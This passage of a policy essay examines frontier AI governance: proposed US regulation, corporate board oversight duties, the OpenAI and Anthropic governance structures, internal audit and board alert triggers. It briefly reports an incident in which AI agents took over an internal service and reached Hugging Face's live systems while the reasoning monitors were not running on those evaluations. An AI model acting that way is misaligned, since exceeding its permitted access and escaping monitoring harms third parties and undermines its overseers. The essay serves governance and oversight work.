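Another option is to make the default depend on the evidence. A model that had crossed a dangerous threshold would need a written decision before release, while other models could go on sale when the deadline passed. CAISI could then concentrate on the riskiest models. But companies would have another reason not to look for dangerous abilities.

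Khan also questions the plan to build a network of private assessors. There are only about five frontier developers, so the government might be able to assess them itself more quickly and with fewer conflicts of interest. The same objection applies to the FRONTIER Act's verifiers. Government assessors would still need scarce specialists, but the companies would not be their clients.

### Amodei's plan

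Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, would give the government more power than OpenAI's blueprint does. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) contrasted the pace of AI with the slowness of political institutions. Anthropic's accompanying framework proposed a testing system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse releases that failed the tests.

His November essay went further. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators with access like that of employees, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Under his proposal, the government could also block risky training.

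The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days between training a frontier model and using it for research on better AI. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February. If training had ended that day, the rule would have barred Anthropic from using the model for such research until at least 25 April, more than two weeks after it announced the model. The rule would not itself delay sales, so a legislature would need another rule for models that are dangerous in customers' hands.

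Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

Critics consider the plan too weak. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. These figures depend on a speculative forecasting model, but the reasoning is sound. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

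In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the plan to a driver in fog near a precipice who slows down slightly when they should stop. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible and negotiating an international slowdown. Amodei replies that a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

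The wait looks more useful as a way to give officials time to act on a report, though these critics judge it mainly as a way to slow AI down. In 60 days, a competent regulator could question Heron's developer, run its own tests and, if it had the power, issue a stop order before Heron helped to build its successor. Fourteen days would probably be too short for all this.

### Hassabis's standards body

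In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes a US standards body modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. Developers would at first share models voluntarily for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States.

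The body would define frontier models by their scores on regularly updated tests, so it could cover an efficient model that fell below a computing threshold. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. But the plan focuses on release and sets no comparable test for models that stay inside a company.

Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry, which would help the body hire specialists and buy computing power. This could solve much of CAISI's staffing problem, but the body would depend on the companies it judges. Government supervision might limit this conflict of interest. Fortune (2026) notes that only the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA, has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation, but the SEC's expertise is in finance.

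### The charge of regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had criticized Amodei's November plan as regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve their own interests. The suspicion is natural when the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all ask for regulation, because large companies can afford audits and lawyers more easily than new rivals can, and an official slowdown could protect their lead.

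In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn this charge before, and says the company has tried to put "prudence over profit". Outsiders can't verify a motive, but they can check which companies the rules would burden. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, and the FRONTIER Act reserves its verifiers for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI. A waiting period that applied only to frontier models would also delay the leading companies while their rivals caught up.

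Khan has a more convincing version of the worry, about the tests. OpenAI's blueprint would have CAISI develop its methods with the companies and rely partly on their measurements. A company that helped design a hacking test could steer it towards tasks its own safeguards handle well. Even a strict approval law would then let dangerous models through, and the government's endorsement would make them look safer than they were.

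Officials can't exclude the companies, which employ most of the people who understand frontier models. Khan recommends that the public body publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over the tests. Hassabis proposes that the standards body eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers can't train their models to pass them. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for auditors, which would make sense for the regulator's staff too.

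## What a board must do and what it can do

A board of directors can nearly always stop a release, even though a regulator may have no power to do so. Delaware law puts a corporation's business under its board's direction, so the directors of Heron's developer could order managers to delay the model, end its training or switch it off. It is much less clear when directors must act, and whether the people who choose the directors would let them act.

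### The duty of oversight

The duty comes from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company. Prosecutors accused Caremark of paying doctors to refer patients to it, and the company paid about $250 million in fines and reimbursements. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. The judge, William Allen, approved a settlement that gave the shareholders very little, but wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure important information reaches them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty and described two ways a board can breach it:

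- The directors make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting a serious risk to the board.
- They have a system but knowingly fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring its warnings.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned a board that had no system for overseeing food safety. Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had known of positive listeria tests, but the board had no food safety committee, no schedule for discussing food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors pointed out that Blue Bell had to follow government food safety rules and that managers briefed the board on operations. The Delaware Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. The case later settled for $60 million.

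The Boeing ruling of 2021 involved both kinds of failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. According to the shareholders' complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and managers mentioned the subject only when they chose to. The directors treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem, and the aircraft kept flying until the second. Judge Morgan Zurn allowed the case to proceed. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing, and the company agreed to add a director with safety expertise.

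Suppose thieves steal Heron and use it to shut down a bank, and the developer loses half its customers. If the board had never arranged to hear about model security, shareholders could sue as they did at Blue Bell. If the board had received a report in February that the weights were poorly protected and had done nothing, shareholders could sue over the ignored warning. But if the directors had discussed the report for an hour and wrongly decided that the protection was adequate, they would almost certainly not be held liable, because the duty requires directors to try, and courts rarely second-guess the decisions of those who do.

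### Why plaintiffs rarely win

Allen called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. Shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were neglecting their job. Neither carelessness nor a terrible outcome is enough.

Shareholders also have to make much of their case before they can question anyone under oath. The claim belongs to the company, so they must first convince a judge that the current board can't fairly decide whether to sue. Their main evidence is usually the board's own papers, and Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in 2025. Most of these lawsuits fail at this stage, and nearly all the rest settle. Meta's directors settled a case over privacy violations for $190 million in 2025, after the trial had begun.

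Any money recovered goes to the company, so the families of the people who died in the Boeing crashes received nothing from that settlement. The duty works mostly because directors are frightened into asking for reports. It probably does this fairly well, because a board can protect itself with little effort by setting up a committee and keeping minutes, though it can do both without learning much.

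### Catastrophic risk when nobody has broken the law

The Caremark, Blue Bell and Boeing cases all involved heavily regulated companies. Delaware judges have been reluctant to apply the duty of oversight to activities that are dangerous but legal. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed a claim that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of the coming mortgage crisis, because judging business risk is part of a director's job.

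The closest precedent for AI is probably the case of SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers hid malicious code in one of its products and reached thousands of its customers. The board had gone more than two years without a report on cybersecurity. A Delaware judge still dismissed the shareholders' claim in 2022, partly because they had not alleged that the company broke any law and partly because they had not shown bad faith.

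A shareholder of an AI company could reply that safety is as central to the company's business as food safety was to Blue Bell's. This argument would be stronger at Anthropic or OpenAI, whose founding documents make humanity's benefit part of the company's purpose. But no Delaware court has ruled on it in a case about frontier AI, and I expect other directors to avoid liability the same way SolarWinds' directors did.

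Even if the argument succeeded, the duty would protect outsiders only indirectly. Directors must watch for dangers that could hurt the company, and a disaster that harms outsiders usually hurts the company too. But if a model were likely to harm outsiders in ways nobody could trace to the developer, shareholders would have no loss to sue over.

California's SB 53 may have changed this more than its small fines suggest. A large frontier developer now breaks the law if it fails to follow its published safety framework, so a board that ignores the framework is ignoring legal compliance, the area its oversight duty covers most clearly. Delaware directors also can't knowingly let a company break the law because the profits exceed the penalty, so a director who approved a violation for that reason could be personally liable, however small the fine.

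### Three properties a board needs

The duty of oversight can push directors to find out about Heron. Whether they would then stop it depends on three other things:

- **Authority:** can the board, or one of its committees, halt a release or a training run?
- **Independence:** are the directors free of the managers and investors who would lose money?
- **Mandate:** do the directors' legal duties rank safety above profit?

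An ordinary board has plenty of authority, but its directors owe their loyalty to the company and its shareholders. They may delay a dangerous model if they think this serves the company in the long run, and courts would defer to that judgement. However, nothing obliges them to put safety first.

### OpenAI

OpenAI has two boards. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board appoints the directors of the for-profit company and can remove them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a series of commitments in return for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the main ones:

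- On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the nonprofit and has "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The SSC can require safeguards, including a halt to a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
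- The SSC's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

These terms are unusually strong. If Heron belonged to OpenAI and had passed every test in the company's framework, the committee could still hold it back because members suspected the tests were too easy. Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC, said the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, according to Fortune (2025).

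The SSC's power over training and internal use is less certain. The memorandum mentions halting releases, but not halting a training run or stopping employees from using a model. But the SSC oversees "model development and deployment", and its approval right may well extend to both. The details are in a contract between the nonprofit and the company, which Not For Private Gain says OpenAI has not published.

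The same group complains that OpenAI has never explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. The memorandum partly addresses this by including every decision that members of the SSC make in that role, so the mission-only rule applies once the committee takes up a matter. The harder cases are matters that never reach the committee, such as a military contract that managers regard as purely commercial.

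Putting the mission first is also not quite the same as putting safety first. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. A director who sincerely believes that delaying a model will let people die of curable diseases could vote to release it for that reason. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy group's review of the restructuring's first year, objects that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its nonprofit mission. However, the memorandum ties directors to the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so rewording the mission elsewhere should not change their duties.

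OpenAI's board oversight is weakest on independence, because nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The agreements gave OpenAI a year to have at least two nonprofit directors who were not on the company's board, including the chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI met this requirement in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, when Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC.

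Christiano is an AI alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. Few companies appoint directors who say such things in public. But Christiano has only one vote. He and Kolter are the only directors who do not also sit on the company's board, so any other member of the SSC must sit on both boards.

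In theory the overlap shouldn't matter for safety decisions, since a director who serves on both boards must follow the mission on each. In practice it is hard to spend one meeting on revenue and then forget about it in the next. Some directors also have interests of their own. The *Report Card* lists several:

- Sam Altman, the chief executive and a director, holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI.
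- Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, an OpenAI business partner.
- Adam D'Angelo holds shares in Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI.

None of this shows that anyone voted badly on a safety question. But the memorandum lets the company's board decide which of its directors count as independent, so outsiders have to trust the board's judgement about its own members.

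The nonprofit must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company, or a charter amendment that removes its sole right to appoint directors. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also reports a promise of advance notice of significant governance changes. Notice is weaker than a veto, though it would give either office time to go to court.

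The arrangement may soon face a harder test, because OpenAI is reportedly planning to sell shares to the public in 2027 or earlier. Under the memorandum, the company needs the nonprofit's written approval to create any other shares with a vote for directors, except in some acquisitions. New shareholders would therefore normally have no say over the board unless the nonprofit agreed. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that these powers, and the SSC's contractual rights, would survive the sale. Even if they do, nine of the nonprofit's eleven directors would also be running a listed company whose share price might fall whenever the SSC delayed a model.

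### Anthropic

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with up to five trustees who have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the directors and can remove them. The trust's power grew in stages, and *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) dates the trust's right to elect a majority to February 2026.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the sale, the seven co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. That vote elects the three directors the trust doesn't choose.

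This strengthened the founders more than it weakened the trust. According to the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, ordinary shareholders elected two directors before the sale, and investors with preferred shares elected one. The founders' share can now decide all three seats. It lapses if the group that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

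Outside investors have little formal power over Anthropic. Amazon and Google own about 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, but their shares carry no general vote. They also supply Anthropic with computing power, and Zinner notes that suppliers' contracts give them rights that their shares don't, such as setting conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing. Nobody has shown that a supplier used those rights to influence a decision about safety.

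The trust has several weaknesses as a check on managers:

- **It can't stop a model itself.** The registration statement denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. If they disliked a decision to release Heron, they could advise against it or replace directors, which might take longer than the release.
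- **It has been slow to fill its seats.** A director resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still empty in October. The trust's appointees then held three of the six occupied seats, and the chief executive could normally break a tie. For at least four months, the trust's majority existed only on paper.
- **Others may be able to overrule it.** Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that the founders and employees together can do so. That could matter in a crisis, since employees may side with a popular chief executive, as OpenAI's did in 2023.
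- **Its members are mostly not AI specialists.** In October the four trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

The trustees' lack of AI expertise worries me least, since they mainly need to choose good directors and can take advice on AI. It would matter more if the directors they chose lacked that expertise too.

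Anthropic's mandate is weaker than OpenAI's. Its directors follow the usual balancing rule for public benefit corporations, so they could lawfully give a good deal of weight to the expense of delaying Heron, while OpenAI's directors aren't supposed to consider that expense at all.

The sale did make one legal check easier to use. Shareholders of an unlisted public benefit corporation need 2% of its shares to sue over how the board balances competing interests. If the company is listed, they need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, $2 million would buy about 22,500 shares, which many pension funds could easily afford.

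### Alphabet, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have no comparable arrangements. Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, whose co-founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin control a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind's leaders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes through similar shares and is also its chief executive and chairman.

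Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024. It is now part of SpaceX, which Musk also controls. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so its directors' duties are set by Texas law rather than the Delaware cases.

The boards of these companies could order a halt, but a controlling shareholder who opposed it could soon remove a director who insisted on it. A halt therefore depends on whether that shareholder is cautious. A cautious founder with a majority of the votes could stop a model faster than a committee could.

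Outside shareholders can still win some changes through the courts. In 2025 Alphabet settled a lawsuit over its antitrust troubles by agreeing to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance. However, that lawsuit relied on alleged lawbreaking, and a committee for legal compliance won't necessarily examine what Gemini, Google's main AI model, can do.

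The ratings below are judgements about each company's formal rules in late 2026.

| Developer | Authority | Independence | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Strong for releases; uncertain for training and internal use | Partial: two of eleven nonprofit directors are outside the company's board | Strong: only the mission counts in safety decisions |
| **Anthropic** | Partial: the board can halt a model, but the trust can't | Partial: the trust elects four of seven directors | Partial: directors must balance safety and profit |
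| **Alphabet** | Partial: the board can act, but the founders can replace it | Weak | Weak |
| **Meta** | Partial: the board can act, but Zuckerberg can replace it | Weak | Weak |
| **xAI** | Partial: SpaceX's board can act, but Musk controls the company | Weak | Weak |

OpenAI has the best rules on paper, while Anthropic has better protection against investors. No developer is strong on all three properties, and all of them lack independence to some degree. Independence is the hardest to fix by rewriting a charter, because somebody has to choose the directors, and the people with the strongest claim to do so usually have money or reputations at stake.

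### What the safety frameworks promise

A safety framework could make up for some of these gaps by giving the board a definite role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from practice in aviation, nuclear power and finance. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

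Only three of the twelve companies described a board risk committee, and nine scored 10% or less on board oversight. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company with an excellent committee that its framework never mentions would score badly. The scoring also involves judgement, and two of the paper's co-authors, Campos and Papadatos, helped design the standard. A low percentage therefore doesn't show that a company is reckless. But boards are one of the few subjects on which AI companies could copy older industries, without needing a scientific breakthrough. If a company took the best governance practice from each of its peers, it would score 75% on governance, compared with a median of 20%.

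The scores also predate SB 53, which took effect the following month. The law requires large developers to describe their internal governance but does not require a board committee. It therefore gives them little reason to create one.

### A committee required by law

In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (*Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, 2025), Fan and Nguyen propose amending state corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety. They argue that the unusual structures of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI create conflicts without reliably protecting safety, and cite the departure of safety researchers from OpenAI in 2024.

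The committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. It would recommend a compliance framework to the full board, require periodic audits and take advice from experts inside and outside the company. The proposal is modeled on the audit committee that listed companies must already have. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association could publish a list of willing candidates.

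They accept that the rule would cost startups money, but consider the danger serious enough to justify it. The cost is trivial for a frontier developer, because three directors' fees would be a tiny fraction of the budget for a single training run. It would matter more to a small company that builds a scheduling app on someone else's model, and a sensible law would exempt such companies, perhaps by using SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer. That definition would also cover Alphabet and Meta, which are not startups.

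I find other objections more serious. The committee would only advise the full board, so a board that wanted to release Heron could ignore its advice. At Meta, Zuckerberg would ultimately appoint the committee's members, and he could still remove them even if they passed a formal test of independence, which mostly covers jobs and payments. A candidate list run by venture capitalists would do little to help, because they invest in these companies.

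There may also be too few candidates who are both expert and independent, because most people who understand frontier models well have worked for a developer, hold shares in one or hope to be hired by one. A strict independence rule could exclude nearly all of them, while a loose one would let in directors with the conflicts it was meant to prevent. Expert directors may also fail to watch a company closely. An accounting professor chaired the audit committee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

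Finally, a company can choose which state's corporate law governs it. If Delaware required the committee, a developer could reincorporate in Texas, as SpaceX did for other reasons. A federal law, or a state law that applied to any developer doing business in the state, would be harder to avoid.

The proposal would still be an improvement at companies that have no such committee. Directors could no longer claim that safety was nobody's job on the board, and shareholders could later use the committee's minutes to show that directors had ignored a warning. To do more, the law would have to copy the strongest part of OpenAI's agreements and let the committee itself halt a model. It would also have to stop a controlling shareholder from dismissing members for using that power. Founders would fight that protection much harder than the cost of three more directors.

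## How a board learns about danger

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and the board of almost any developer can hold back a model, but only if their members know of a reason to. Jonas Schuett of GovAI warns in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the executives who brief part-time directors may say what they think the board wants to hear. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The directors answer for the company's risks, but the people they supervise know much more about them.

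### Where a warning can stop

Suppose Heron's hacking scores jump on 20 March, during a new round of training. Before the directors can vote on what to do, the warning has to get past five people or groups. Any of them can stop it without acting in bad faith:

1. **The engineer** who sees the jump on a chart may blame a faulty test, or may simply be pleased.
2. **The engineer's manager** decides whether to tell the safety team. The manager has a deadline, and a retest could delay the run.
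3. **The safety team** retests Heron, finds that it is still below the company's threshold and may see no reason to go further.
4. **The executives** choose what to tell the board. "Heron has improved at hacking but remains below our threshold" would be true, but directors wouldn't learn how fast it was improving.
5. **The staff who assemble the board papers** may have stopped accepting material two weeks before the meeting, or may put that sentence on page 140.

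If each of the five people in the reporting chain passed on 80% of serious warnings, the directors would hear about 0.8^5, or 33%, of them. At 95% each, the directors would still miss almost a quarter. With two people at 80% each, they would hear about 64%. These percentages are invented, but they suggest that a company should shorten the chain as well as urge everyone in it to be more careful.

At least some of the warnings before the Hugging Face breach went no further than the team that saw the agents' messages in May and the on-call staff who handled the alert in June.

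### The three lines of defence

Most listed companies, and banks in particular, divide responsibility for risk into three "lines of defence":

- **The teams that build and sell the product** are responsible for its risks. Heron's researchers have to test it and fix what they find.
- **The risk function** gives those teams expert help, monitors them and challenges their decisions. A chief risk officer usually leads it. At an AI developer, it might be a safety team that can object to wider use of Heron.
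- **Internal audit** checks whether everyone else's controls work. It has no part in building Heron or managing its risks.

Internal audit reports to the board so that it is free to dispute the chief executive's account of the risks. For example, a chief risk officer might tell directors that a model is unlikely to cause serious harm. The head of internal audit might then tell them that the safety team reached this conclusion by leaving out the hardest tests.

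Adding reviewers does not always help a board. If internal auditors, outside auditors and compliance staff each send their own reports, directors may suffer from what Schuett calls "assurance fatigue", or may wrongly assume that the reports together cover every subject. The reviewers therefore need to coordinate their work and, where they can, write a single report.

### The case for internal audit

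Schuett argued in 2023 that no frontier developer seemed to have an internal audit function, and that one would be useful in three ways.

Auditors could find weaknesses in how a company manages risk. The people who develop a model often run the tests during training, so they have a reason to play down alarming results. An auditor could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge the developers' interpretation, or ask why the company never tested for an ability that its rivals test for. Auditors could also check whether the company follows its safety framework, because a pause is so expensive that staff have a strong incentive to decide that existing safeguards are good enough.

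Besides giving directors an independent source of information, auditors could be a contact for whistleblowers. If a research lead threatened to fire anyone who spoke up, an engineer could go to the auditors, who could take the matter to the board without disclosing secrets outside the company.

Internal audit has drawbacks. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in its methods and delayed the release by further weeks or months. Researchers may resent the extra questions, and executives often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent. The board itself could hire, pay and dismiss the head of internal audit to reduce that influence.

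The shortage of skilled people may be the hardest problem. Internal auditors have traditionally worked on finance, and very few understand frontier AI. Schuett suggests that developers train some auditors in AI and some AI governance specialists in auditing. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but those auditors had established methods, while methods for auditing frontier AI safety still had to be invented.

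### Setting up an audit team

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lays out the practical choices involved in setting up internal audit.

Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it or the company's decision-making. Checking the model gives the most direct evidence of danger, but the findings go out of date quickly and the work can delay a release. Reviewing decision-making is cheaper and the findings last longer, but they may not reflect what happens in practice. Equifax, a credit reporting company, had risk registers and written procedures before its 2017 data breach, yet it failed to patch a known flaw that hackers then exploited.

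The surrounding systems, such as access controls, logs and incident response, look like a good place to start, because auditors can borrow established methods from computer security. On the Hugging Face breach, Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". An auditor could have found that gap beforehand by asking which kinds of work the monitors covered.

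A company can employ its own auditors, outsource all the auditing to a firm, or combine the two. Its own auditors know its systems and can work without sharing secrets outside the company, but outsiders may doubt their independence. An outside firm can start sooner and seems more independent, though it knows less about the company and may hope to sell it other services. Monzo, a British bank, began with a fully outsourced team in 2018 and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

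Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit inside the company who brings in specialists as needed. This would ease the skills shortage, since a developer wouldn't need a full-time expert in every subject. Anyone who moved from the safety team to the audit team would have to wait before auditing controls they had helped to design.

Professional standards expect internal auditors to see whatever they need, but each extra person with access to model weights or security details makes theft a little easier. Companies can limit this risk with supervised rooms and short, monitored sessions. OpenAI similarly gave Apollo Research temporary, rate-limited access to the reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. If a company withholds technical evidence, its auditors should tell the board that they can offer only limited assurance. Auditors also need interviews and incident records, because they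 can't tell from written procedures alone whether anyone follows them.

Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, but a frontier developer's model may have changed greatly by then. More frequent audits would take time from the safety staff who are supposed to be reducing the risk, so Gomez and colleagues would use them selectively, for example after an incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities. They would also automate some checks, such as whether logs are complete.

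The EU's Code of Practice gives companies a reason to set up an internal audit team. According to Gomez and colleagues, its eighth commitment requires a company that has signed to decide who will assess whether its risk management works, record that decision, and have the results of the assessment reported to the board or an equivalent body. An internal audit team could make the assessment, but the Code leaves the structure to the company, which might instead give the work to a few people who depend on the chief executive for promotion.

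### What a board should receive

Directors need a report short enough to read and specific enough to act on. The sample report below is for a board committee that meets on 15 March, and all its numbers are invented.

| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Distance to each capability threshold** | Hacking: 30 of 100 tasks, up from 24 in December; threshold 50. Automated AI research: 35 of 80 tasks, up from 22; threshold 60. |
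| **Internal deployments since the last meeting** | 1,400 employees can now use Heron, up from 60. Since 2 February it has edited training code, with human approval. |
| **Monitoring coverage** | Coding: 90% of agents' working hours. Hacking tests: none. Overall: 81%. |
| **Incidents and near misses** | No incidents and four near misses. Staff took 19 days to notice one of them. |
| **Overdue safeguards** | Three of 14. The worst is two-person approval for copying model weights, now 63 days late. |
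| **Dissent from safety staff** | Two of nine reviewers opposed wider use of Heron. Their own statements follow in full. |

Directors need to see earlier scores alongside the latest ones to judge how quickly a model is approaching each threshold. Heron has covered about 60% of the distance to both the hacking and AI research thresholds. At last quarter's pace, it would reach the hacking threshold in another ten months and the AI research threshold in less than six. A director who saw only the latest scores would have no reason to ask about AI research first.

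Averages can also mislead. Suppose Heron's agents spent 900,000 hours on coding and 100,000 on hacking tests, and monitors covered 90% of the coding but none of the tests. Overall coverage would be 81%, which would sound reassuring even though nobody was watching the hacking tests, the most dangerous work.

Dissent is the easiest item for managers to leave out and probably the hardest to interpret. If nobody objects, the staff may all agree, or they may be afraid. According to CBS News, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October say their dismissal will make safety workers afraid to raise concerns, while OpenAI says the three committed a "breach of trust". An internal auditor could collect objections in confidence and give the committee the reasons without the names.

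The risk function should write this report, since it knows the subject best. Internal audit should add a page on how far directors can trust it. In this case, the auditors might write that the hacking scores are sound but the count of near misses is probably too low, because nobody monitored the hacking tests.

### Triggers between meetings

Like a regulator's quarterly summary, a board report can be out of date within days. In this example the next meeting is on 15 June:

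- **15 March:** The committee reads that Heron can do 30 of the 100 hacking tasks and seems ten months from the threshold.
- **20 March:** After more training, Heron can do 44.
- **25 April:** It reaches 50 and crosses the threshold.
- **15 June:** The committee learns of both changes, 87 days after the jump and 51 days after Heron crossed the threshold.

Nobody has lied to the directors. If anything, the March report led them to worry about AI research instead of hacking.

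Event-based triggers can close this gap for boards as well as for regulators. The committee could require an alert within 48 hours whenever:

- a model covers half its remaining distance to a threshold;
- a model gains a new power, such as launching training runs without approval;
- an agent reaches an outside system without permission or takes control of an internal one;
- monitoring fails, or someone switches it off, for more than a day;
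- managers overrule the safety team, or its head resigns or loses the job.

Heron was 20 tasks short of the threshold on 15 March and covered 14 of them in one jump, so the first rule would apply. The committee would hear by 22 March, 34 days before Heron crossed the threshold, and could demand better safeguards or stop the training. The alert should go to the committee's chair, the head of internal audit and the chief executive at the same time. Ideally the testing software would send it automatically, bypassing all five places where a warning can stop.

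The same list would have covered the internal-service takeover that OpenAI's responders found on 5 July 2026. Under a 48-hour rule, the SSC's chair would have learned of it by 7 July, four days before the agents got into Hugging Face's live systems.

A trigger can fire only if the company measures the right thing often enough. If it had tested Heron's hacking skills only once a quarter, nobody would have seen the jump on 20 March. A trigger can also be too sensitive. If Heron's true success rate stayed at 30% and its results on different tasks were independent, the difference between two runs of the test would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 6.5 tasks. A rise of five or more tasks would then occur by chance about a quarter of the time, and a rise of ten or more about 7%. Setting the trigger at half the distance, which is ten tasks here, would prevent many false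 alarms. The company could prevent most of the rest by repeating the test before the 48 hours were up.

An audit is too slow to replace the alert. Even the rapid reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks. A review that began on 22 March would end in May, after Heron had crossed the threshold.

### Evidence from banks in 2008

Nobody has yet measured whether better reporting to the board makes AI developers safer. The closest evidence comes from banks, because some had much stronger risk functions than others when the financial crisis began.

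*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. It combined six facts about each bank into an index. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether that person was an executive, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were about the board's risk committee: whether any independent member had worked in finance, and whether the committee met more often than average.

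Banks that scored higher in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 11% less "tail risk", the average loss on a bank's shares over its worst 5% of trading days. The differences in bad loans and tail risk seemed to come mainly from the board committee, and the difference in profits from the risk officer's standing.

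Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, the reduction in tail risk was 5% to 13%, depending on the method. The average bank's shares fell 4.7% on those worst days, so a stronger risk function would have modestly reduced the fall, to between 4.1% and 4.4%.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, looked more directly at who the risk officer reports to. They began with 372 American banks but could find reporting lines for only 85. The chief risk officer reported to the board in seven of these and to the chief executive in six. Shares in the banks where the officer reported to the board returned about 24 percentage points more between July 2007 and December 2008 than shares in banks with neither arrangement, after adjusting for other differences. Shares in the banks where the officer reported to the chief executive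 returned about 28 points less.

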